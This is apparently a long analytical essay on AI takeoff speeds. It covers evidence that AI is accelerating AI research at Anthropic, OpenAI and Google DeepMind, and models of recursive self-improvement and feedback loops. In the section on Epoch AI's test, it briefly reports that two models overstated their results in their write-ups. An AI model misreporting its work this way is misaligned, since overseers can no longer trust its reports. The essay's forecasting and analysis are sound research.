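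Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes both 1.1 and 1.4, so it understates the uncertainty.

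METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for most of it by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

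Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the trend in AECI, but they have to trust METR on how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is what matters most for a takeoff. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

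Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

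The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of capabilities progress before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in early November that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

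### Other explanations for the trend

A change in training methods may explain Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the assessment by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were too weak at the time to be the cause. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in this way until late 2025. Since each company sped up once, by a similar factor, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup couldn't have come from a later shift to the same large-scale reinforcement learning.

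This explanation is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a company can move existing compute into a more productive kind of training. The gain would still count as software efficiency, but people would have produced it. The explanation is also consistent with METR's statement that other factors contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then, and METR's evidence on that point is among the material Anthropic removed.

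Another possibility is that progress made a single jump. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger and more capable class than its earlier Opus models, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the first Mythos model may have used more compute than expected from the trend. In that case, progress could slow again once compute returned to trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI data with a jump at Mythos and found a good fit if progress was also 1.63 times as fast afterwards as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that a jump alone could fit the data from public models, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Adding the newest of these raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

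### What a doubling would require

Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If software and physical compute used to contribute equally to growth in effective compute, and physical compute is still growing at its old rate, software must supply all the extra growth by improving three times as fast as before. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

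Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown faster than before, tripling the pace of progress takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate a 4- to 9-fold speed-up in labour. The table applies the same two steps to several readings of Anthropic's trend, assuming that software efficiency used to triple each year.

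| Reading of the trend | Overall pace | Pace of software progress | Software growth per year | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4-fold | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.8 | 7-fold | 3 |
| dprkay's slope after the jump | 1.63 | 2.3 | 12-fold | 5 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 | 2.8 | 22-fold | 8 |
| Top of METR's interval | 2.8 | 4.6 | 160-fold | 21 |

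To increase effective compute a thousandfold within a year, software has to contribute a factor of 27 to 113. METR's main estimate is just below that range, so if these assumptions hold, Anthropic's software may already be improving almost fast enough for the slowest kind of fast takeoff. But the lower end of the range also requires a laboratory to triple its number of chips and use all of them in a single training run. The assumptions could also be wrong. Labour accounts for less of the speed-up if researchers have received much more compute for experiments, and software has improved less than the scores suggest if Anthropic's models have become better tuned to benchmarks.

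The required labour speed-up grows over time because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. If a laboratory used to sustain its pace by doubling research effort every year, it would need to increase effort eightfold every year to sustain three times that pace. It couldn't hire people that quickly, so AI would have to supply most of the growth. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which seems to agree with that estimate, but such self-reports have been badly wrong before.

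### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

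A success rate of 46% can save a lot of time if failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task personally if the agent fails. At October's 46% success rate, the average time falls to just under two hours, so the work goes 1.5 times as fast. At March's rate, it would have gone only 1.1 times as fast. These gains apply only to tasks that researchers hand over, and researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to fail.

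AI agents' weakness at writing inference code matters for a software explosion because faster code for running models is one of the few improvements that don't require long training runs or large experiments. If agents are poor at this work, the quickest part of the loop in which AI improves AI still depends on people.

The agents also use a lot of computing power. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest tenth of users increased their use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures rose steeply, but they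 measure what AI is used for and how much it costs, not how much faster models improve.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), the safety report for its new model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and says that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

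At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He gave no measurement, so his remark is weaker evidence than the safety report. But the two statements can both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, and AI may be supplying much of the increase. Taking the AI away would then slow progress, even though adding it had not raised progress above the earlier trend.

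A similar point applies to Anthropic. Comparing present with past progress can underestimate AI's contribution if progress would otherwise have slowed, or overestimate it if a new method arrived at the same time. The randomised experiments that Cunningham and colleagues propose would avoid both problems, but no company has published one at this scale.

### Can AI invent a better method?

AI could speed up research by doing only the engineering, but a feedback loop without people would also need AI to come up with new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI and compared their results with those of a recent human method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their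 results in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it. The experiment covers only one method, and few human researchers could have invented it on request either. Even so, the task was close to ideal for AI, with a clear goal, a measurable score and a budget for trying things.

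Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving them two research questions whose answers human researchers had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results match the pattern in OpenAI's figures and METR's assessment, where AI contributed most to well-specified tasks.

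Models are improving quickly, so these results may not hold for long. They don't contradict the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic, since AI could multiply a researcher's output several times without contributing any original ideas. Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts once AI has replaced every human researcher, and these results suggest that AI was still far from doing so in the autumn of 2026.

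### Whether the acceleration will compound

If Anthropic's pace stays at double the old rate, ten years' worth of progress will take five years. If the pace instead doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, the first two years' worth will take a year, the next two will take six months, and the last two will take about three weeks. All ten will take slightly less than two years. Forecasts for the next few years therefore depend much more on whether the speedup compounds than on whether it is now 1.4 or 1.9.

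Cotra treats compounding as a reasonable default and says that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each improvement in AI raises the labour speed-up by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR found no bottleneck for the coming year, which gives this assumption some support, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted. One year of data from one company is too little to show whether the trend is still getting steeper or steepened only once. Fixed compute could also impose a ceiling that would not be visible while laboratories keep adding chips.

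Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 AI struggled with high school competitions, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

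Patel's forecast depends on the premise that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI excels. Current systems are much better at solving well-defined problems than at asking deep new questions. Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research, because laboratories mostly want methods that work and don't need a theory of why they do. A system that combined known ideas from neighbouring fields could make a great deal of progress. He gives the example of the transformer, which a friend who works in AI believes people could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas.

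A computer can check a formal proof in mathematics with little compute, but in AI research, testing a new training method may take a large experiment. Epoch AI's test is also fairly direct evidence against Patel's premise, since the models had a well-defined problem and still recovered little of the gain that human researchers had achieved. The premise is more plausible for newer models and for improvements that researchers can test on a small scale.

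In his essay *Where's the intelligence explosion?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam expects a slower course. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he converted its score to the public index, using a Claude Opus model as a common reference point. Such a check tests whether a company's own choice of benchmarks makes its progress look faster. This kind of doubt assumes that a real explosion would be visible on a scale common to all developers. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 gives the doubt some support. However, an acceleration inside one laboratory could take time to appear in public scores, because companies don't release their best models immediately.

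Ege Erdil, who wrote the article with Barnett on why a software explosion would probably fizzle, also expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion published in late November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is still a substantial chance for an event that would have to happen within about two years. His median estimate for the automation of all work was 2040. The argument he made with Barnett depends on extra labour being a poor substitute for experiments and for the tasks that AI can't yet do. The present acceleration doesn't refute this, because laboratories have been adding chips throughout and people still do the remaining tasks. IFP, an American think tank, similarly says that the evidence supports rapid progress towards automated AI research,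 but that how much acceleration this will cause is less well understood.

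## Whether a fast takeoff needs a rapid gain in any one of them

A thousandfold gain in effective compute within a year requires at least one of the three quantities to grow tenfold or more. But a fast takeoff might need much less than a thousandfold gain. If a small gain is enough to go from human-level AI to AI far beyond it, chips and software could provide that gain in a year by improving at their current pace. Moderate gains in several of the quantities might also speed one another up, so that none has to be fast at the start.

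### Distance divided by speed

Davidson's 2023 framework treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed:

*takeoff time ≈ effective compute gap ÷ average speed of crossing it*

The gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. This gap comes before the rise from human-level AI to far more capable AI, but the division works for any two levels of ability.

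*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the framework, estimates the speed for the previous decade and offers a guess at how it might change during the crossing, when AI would be helping with research but spending would be running into limits.

| OOMs per year | More spending | Cheaper compute | Better algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous decade | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
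| While crossing the gap | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

At 1 OOM a year, gaps of 1, 4 and 8 OOMs take one, four and eight years to cross. Crossing a 1-OOM gap in a year would be a fast takeoff. Over that year, spending would rise about threefold, software efficiency 2.5-fold and computation per dollar by about a quarter. AI has had gains this rapid for a decade, so if the gap is 1 OOM, a fast takeoff doesn't need an unusually rapid gain in any of the three.

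Davidson's Full Takeoff Model replaces the constant speed with a simulation. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and how many tasks AI can do. That AI then speeds up software research, chip research and the wider economy, which raises the effective compute in the next step. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the rest, which speeds up the work by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). AI systems would also outnumber the people they replaced and get more of the automated tasks done. If the remaining human tasks hold the work back as much as Davidson guesses, this could raise the factor to as much as 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore speed up research by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by a factor of 4 to 64.

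In this model, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes about 12 years without automation and five with it. When Davidson drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the median fell to about three years, partly because the typical gap shrank to 3.3 OOMs. The gap can't be larger than the total distance from present AI to AI that can do everything, so draws where that distance is short also have small gaps.

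No single quantity drives the takeoff in the median simulation. Two years before full automation, software efficiency and computation per dollar are both doubling every 1.2 years. One year before, software efficiency is doubling in about ten weeks and computation per dollar in under four months. Chips would probably not improve that fast, since new designs take many months to reach data centres in large numbers. Still, the simulation shows how moderate gains can become rapid as full automation approaches.

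### How wide the gap is

In Davidson's tests of which inputs mattered most, the gap came second only to the compute needed to train AI that can do everything. The evidence on it is weak:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would cross the gap, which makes it about 5 OOMs.
- People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. Extended heroically, this gives 120 points for a brain ten times the size. A model ten times as large might need a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be about 2 OOMs.
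- Companies find it hard to automate only part of a job. AI may have to be nearly good enough to do a whole job before it is much use in any of it, which would make the gap smaller.
- Learning to do tasks that take a month might need about 5 OOMs more training compute than learning tasks that take ten seconds. If so, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objects to combining these estimates into one. Brain size shows how ability grows within one kind of mind, whereas the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. AI passed the whole human range in some fields before it reached the bottom of that range in others. Comparisons within one field or species therefore give only lower limits on the gap, and they should be combined by taking the largest rather than the average. By this reasoning, the gap is at least 4 OOMs and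 could exceed 8.

Evidence from 2026 favours the reviewer's view. AI solved famous problems in mathematics that year but recovered only a small part of the gain from a human training method it hadn't seen. Such uneven abilities suggest a wide gap between doing some cognitive work and doing all of it.

The same unevenness could shorten the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence. By the time AI reaches human level at its weakest skill, it could be far better than people at most others. Much of that rise would then already have happened, and the thousandfold gain might be more than the rest requires.

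### The assumptions in late 2026

Several of Davidson's inputs now look too slow. He guessed that world spending on AI compute would double every three years once investors recognised AI's potential, but new capacity has recently grown about 1.9-fold a year. He assumed software efficiency would double every 2.2 years, but most measured rates are two- to fourfold a year. Effective compute has grown about 1 OOM a year, twice the average rate in his simplest calculation. If Anthropic's doubled pace of progress reflects a doubling in the growth rate of effective compute, that rate is now about 2 OOMs a year. The slides' fastest case uses that rate, at which AI crosses a 1-OOM gap in six months.

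There is less room than there was in 2023 to speed up a takeoff by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson thought then that this share could grow by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and expected room for 1 to 2 OOMs to remain by 2030. Counting only AI chips, less than 2 OOMs remained at the end of 2025. Most of his simulated takeoffs of under a year relied on raising this share quickly to cross a small gap.

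Nobody has measured the gap itself, and the answer depends heavily on how much compute the final system is assumed to require. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP. After six years of 2.7-fold annual software gains, that run is equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods, more than 6 OOMs higher. He also tested lower requirements, with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP, only 1.4 OOMs higher. At 1 OOM a year, the developer needs more than six years in the first case and about 17 months in the second.

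Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If they are right, the shorter distance is more plausible for AI research. Their extrapolations don't show how much further AI would have to go to do everything else.

### When one missing ability arrives

Dividing distance by speed assumes that capability improves smoothly as effective compute grows. But AI's other skills might be of limited use until it gains one missing ability, such as learning reliably from experience. Its overall capability could then jump.

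*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps arguments about AI risk, calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain. A 99% finished copy would presumably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. A jump is also possible if only a few breakthroughs remain, because each would account for a large share of the remaining progress. If a hundred remain, the last would probably only slightly improve AI that was already nearly as useful.

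The missing piece could also be more hardware. That would cause a jump only if AI with almost enough compute were much less capable than AI with enough. Capability would have to stop following its earlier relationship with compute, because otherwise the last chips added would bring only the usual improvement.

Davidson's reviewer thought software was quite likely to produce a jump in capability, and that a new prompting method or a change in network design could bring full automation within a few years. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Developers have since trained models to reason this way at length, which partly tests the idea. The scores of OpenAI's models on a public capability index began rising about twice as fast, but full automation did not follow. This is evidence against the most optimistic predictions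 for a single method, though another method could have a larger effect.

Davidson gives about a 6% chance that AI makes a jump around human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. He finds the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing, but the possibility is the main reason he adds about 10 percentage points to his model's probability of a takeoff in under a year.

A new idea that supplies a missing ability is a software gain. Older methods would have needed far more computation to produce the same ability, if they could produce it at all, so software efficiency rises sharply when measured on that ability, though it might barely change on older tasks. The reviewer makes the same point about chain of thought, whose benefits the usual measures of algorithmic efficiency don't capture.

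If ordinary growth in compute carries a model past a threshold where ability rises steeply with compute, ability jumps without rapid growth in any of the three quantities. This is an exception to the claim that a fast takeoff needs a rapid gain in at least one of them. The identity still has only three quantities, but the gap in this case is very small.

### Weak loops that accelerate together

Moderate gains can also combine when AI does the research. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of chip efficiency. Neither loop can accelerate alone, because its returns to research effort, *r*, are below 1. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency, so that number doubles 1.2 times. Each doubling of effort then yields more than a doubling of researchers,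 and progress accelerates. In the growth equation, with no duplication of work, the condition is:

*r(software) + r(chips) > 1*

Davidson and colleagues define an AI-technology explosion as one that needs both better software and better chips. A full-stack explosion also needs AI and robots to build more chips. They think progress is about 90% likely to accelerate with all three feedback loops (better software, better chips and more chips), compared with 50% with the software loop alone.

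Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the idea to a network of research fields whose discoveries help one another. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity (a point where the equations give infinite output) within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough.

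Six years is far too long for a fast takeoff, but most of the rise comes near the end. If the growth rate doubles whenever the level doubles, and the curve reaches infinity after six years, the first tenfold rise takes 5.4 years and the next thousandfold rise takes about seven months. A slow combination of loops could therefore end in a fast takeoff.

Hardware and software also reinforce each other when an innovation saves more computation at larger scale, as the transformer did. The review of Davidson's framework cites measurements in which the efficiency gain from replacing the older LSTM networks with transformers grew roughly as training compute to the power of 0.18. Raising compute from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would therefore make the gain about 150 times as large, though this extrapolates far beyond the small models measured. The effect matters little in a single year, since a tenfold rise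 in compute would make the gain only 1.5 times as large.

Trammell and Korinek, who review economists' models of full automation, conclude that automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not produce it alone. Their conclusion concerns economic output, which can lag far behind AI capability, so it doesn't rule out software improvements rapidly raising capability. It does suggest that automated production, the slowest feedback loop to begin, may have the most dependable effect.

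### Why combinations start slowly

Better chips can only make a software explosion faster. But if software progress can't keep accelerating without them, the explosion can't happen until they arrive. In the example where each loop has an *r* of 0.6, suppose automation makes software research eight times as fast and the first doubling of software efficiency takes about three weeks. Each later doubling takes 1.6 times as long as the one before, so the fifth takes nearly five months and all five take just under a year. New chips would take at least that long to arrive in useful numbers, so the hardware loop would start to contribute only after software progress had slowed considerably.

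In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough on its own, and a full-stack explosion begins at about the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024. In their bumpier scenario, software improves rapidly by about 3 orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware feedback loops drive progress later. In their rapid scenario, software improves by 6 orders of magnitude or more and produces AI good enough to shorten the delays in making chips, so the hardware loops start quickly.

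*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the time to go once around a feedback loop its generation time. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite period. But if generations can't get shorter than some minimum, only a finite number fit, so capability can't reach infinity in that period however much each generation adds.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time each loop can take. Progress could speed up while AI shortened the loops, then settle into steady exponential growth at a much faster rate, and later level off. The six-year singularity is therefore better read as a warning of rapid growth, and its last few months would probably take longer than the equations imply. By the same reasoning, a combination of loops can't run faster than its slowest necessary loop. Ord's examples range from seconds for improving the program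 around a model, to months for better pretraining, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced lithography.

### Days, a year and a decade

AI can improve the tools and instructions around an existing model, or fine-tune it, within days. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected improvements of this kind have each raised performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. One such discovery, combined with moving all of a lab's chips to research, would give about 1 to 1.8 OOMs. But current models already use many of these methods, and Ord expects repeated improvements around a fixed model to run out quickly. A takeoff in days therefore needs either a very small gap or a missing ability to arrive. A training run that took months could still produce a sudden jump on the day it finished.

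Over a year, at recent rates, software would contribute about 0.4 OOMs and better chips 0.2. Tripling a laboratory's chips and moving them all to research would contribute 0.8, for a total of 1.4. If the laboratory put every chip into one training run instead, the total would be about 2 OOMs. A laboratory could therefore cross a gap of up to 2 OOMs in a year without any speed-up in chip or software research, although it would have to give up most other uses of its chips. Crossing 3 OOMs in a year would require faster software progress, because AI-designed chips would arrive too late to supply more than part of the difference.

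Over a decade, continued growth at recent rates would add about 4.3 OOMs from software, 1.2 to 1.7 from better chips and 2.5 to 3 from more chips. The total of 8 to 9 OOMs would cross even the widest gap Davidson considers plausible. Investors could hardly finance that many chips unless AI greatly enlarged the economy, so the estimate already assumes some of the economic feedback in the 2026 model. A decade is also long enough for AI-designed chips and robot-built factories to help produce better chips and factories. In the gradual scenario, effective compute eventually doubles within months or less, so a fast takeoff could follow several years of unremarkable progress.

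## Which of the three is most uncertain

At recent rates, a laboratory would gain about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year from more chips, 0.2 from better chips and 0.4 from software. Any of these rates could change during a takeoff. Many writers think the software rate is the hardest to predict, but the answer can depend on what "most uncertain" means.

### Three meanings of "most uncertain"

"Most uncertain" can mean having the widest range of possible growth. In this sense, software is more uncertain than chips if better software could add between 0 and 5 OOMs in a year and more chips could add between 0.5 and 1.4.

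A yes-or-no question, such as whether a feedback loop would accelerate, is more uncertain the closer the probability *p* of a yes is to one half. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half.

Uncertainty can also mean the share of the variance in the final outcome that comes from one quantity. This depends on how much the quantity matters as well as how little people know about it. If a quantity has a probability *p* of adding *G* OOMs and otherwise adds nothing, then:

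*variance of the gain = p(1 − p) × G²*

The three meanings can produce three different answers, as in this invented example:

| Quantity | Possible gain | Chance | *p*(1 − *p*) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 0.2 OOMs | 50% | 0.25 | 1% |
| Better chips | 2 OOMs | 20% | 0.16 | 56% |
| Better software | 5 OOMs | 2% | 0.02 | 43% |

In this example, software has the widest range, an increase in the number of chips has the probability closest to one half, and better chips account for most of the variance. Anyone ranking the real quantities therefore has to say which meaning of "most uncertain" they are using, and over what period.

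### The case for software

The usual argument for software works by elimination. Over a few months, a laboratory can only use chips that already exist or that factories have already started making. At the end of 2025, OpenAI would have had only seven to ten times as many chips even if it had taken every AI chip in the world. A better chip design has no effect until the chips are made and installed, and present chip technology has only about 2 OOMs of efficiency left. Software has no manufacturing step. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software in the near term partly because hardware gains usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

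Software also has limits, but they are much looser. Training runs take months, though developers can shorten them, and nobody knows how many chips the experiments need. Estimates of the total room for improvement range from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

Even the past growth of software efficiency is poorly known. Central estimates range from 0.09 to 1.27 log points a year, a 14-fold spread. By comparison, the two main estimates are 0.28 and 0.40 for computation per dollar, and 0.96 and 1.19 for the world's AI computing capacity. The software estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things, but they would still differ widely without the lowest one.

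Cannell, who argued that hardware leaves little room for a sudden takeoff, came close to accepting this view. In the 2023 exchange he agreed that the main crux for Yudkowsky's scenario seemed to be the "slack in software and scaling laws", provided that AI has no easy way to build nanotechnology that computes far more per joule than brains or current chips. He also thinks there is little slack in software, but he called that argument "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. His concession is useful because he is sceptical of fast takeoff, but it doesn't show how much slack there is.

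*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* turns the same idea into a formula, using its limited pools of improvement in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency:

*takeoff speed = sum over the three pools of (size × share left × rate of use)*

The software pool is the largest, and AI researchers use it up fastest. The rate also rises with the fourth root of investment, because a hundred times the investment allows ten times as many copies of a new AI system. Ten times as many copies are assumed to do √10, or about 3.2, times as much research.

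If developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff as in the model's baseline, the maximum takeoff speed rises from 25.5 to 28 OOMs a year without the effect of extra copies, and from 24 to 52 with it. Some of the inputs are arbitrary, and the post notes that the effect of extra copies may be too strong in the model, because methods that use more computation for each answer leave room for fewer copies.

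The model assumes that the software pool is large and is used quickly, so it is not evidence for either claim. It does show why errors about software would matter most if both assumptions hold. Suppose software supplies 20 of 25 OOMs a year, the other two pools together supply 5, and each figure could be wrong by half. The software figure could then be off by up to 10 OOMs a year, and the figure for the other two by at most 2.5. In the model, the speed of software progress can also depend on compute, which makes it harder to say how much of the uncertainty comes from each.

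### The chance that each loop accelerates

The table below compares the three feedback loops using estimates from Davidson and colleagues, which set aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Feedback loop | Chance of accelerating alone | *p*(1 − *p*) | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 0.25 | About 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | 65% | 0.23 | About 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | 80% | 0.16 | About 5 OOMs on Earth, 9 more in space |

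Software comes first by this measure, but only by 0.02 over chip technology. The order would reverse if the true chances were 60% for software and 55% for chip technology. Davidson and colleagues call the numbers "very rough", so a difference this small isn't enough to rank one above the other.

The question behind these percentages also has no deadline, so a chip production loop that begins to accelerate after five years counts as a success, even though it contributes nothing to a takeoff that finishes within one year. For a fast takeoff, the relevant event is a large gain within that year. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, software alone has a 57% chance of producing at least three years' progress in one year, so *p*(1 − *p*) is still about 0.25. New factories take years to build, so the chance that the chip production loop makes a comparable contribution in the same time must be very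 small. If it were 2%, *p*(1 − *p*) would be about 0.02. Over one year, software is therefore more uncertain than the chip production loop by a much wider margin than the table suggests.

The probability of one half for software reflects both evidence that its returns to research effort are close to the threshold and how weak that evidence is. Estimates of those returns fall on either side of the threshold, and each has a wide interval.

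### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, is meant to identify which missing facts about software matter most. It drops one assumption of the usual growth equation, that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, if this were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

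He therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, because he treats higher quality and lower cost as interchangeable within a task. Both depend on the level of AI technology, *A*:

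*share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)*

*research output per unit of compute = c × A^η*

Here *μ* measures how quickly better technology extends capability, *η* measures how quickly it raises efficiency, and *c* is a constant.

Neither kind of progress can replace the other. Suppose that AI becomes ever more efficient but can do only half of the tasks. People still have to do the rest, and they hold everything else up. In the model, total research can never exceed:

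*number of human researchers × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))*

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, AI that does half of the tasks can raise research at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute.

Suppose that AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient. The stock of chips is fixed, so each new task takes compute away from the others. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 5,000 more, it can never do more research than 6,000 people, however many tasks AI can do. A workforce capped at that size can't keep progress accelerating when ideas are getting harder to find.

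Each kind of progress has its own returns to research effort. With *λ* and *β* standing for duplication and the difficulty of finding ideas, as in the growth equation, these are:

*efficiency returns = λη ÷ β*

*capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1 − σ)β]*

Efficiency returns are the value of *r* for the efficiency of running AI, and capability returns are the value of *r* for the ceiling that human tasks impose. The lower value eventually determines whether progress accelerates, so a software intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1.

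### From the formulas to data

Nobody can measure *η*, *μ* or *β* separately, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli replaces them with growth rates from a period in which technology and research effort both grew steadily:

*efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort*

*capability returns = (k × s × growth of time horizon) ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]*

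The time horizon is METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can do, and *s* is the share of the horizon's growth that came from software. The tail index, *k*, describes how quickly the hours of work fall as tasks get longer, which determines how much more work a longer horizon automates. At the central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

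| Input | Central value | Range | Share of uncertainty it would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Growth of research effort | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Tail index, *k* | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
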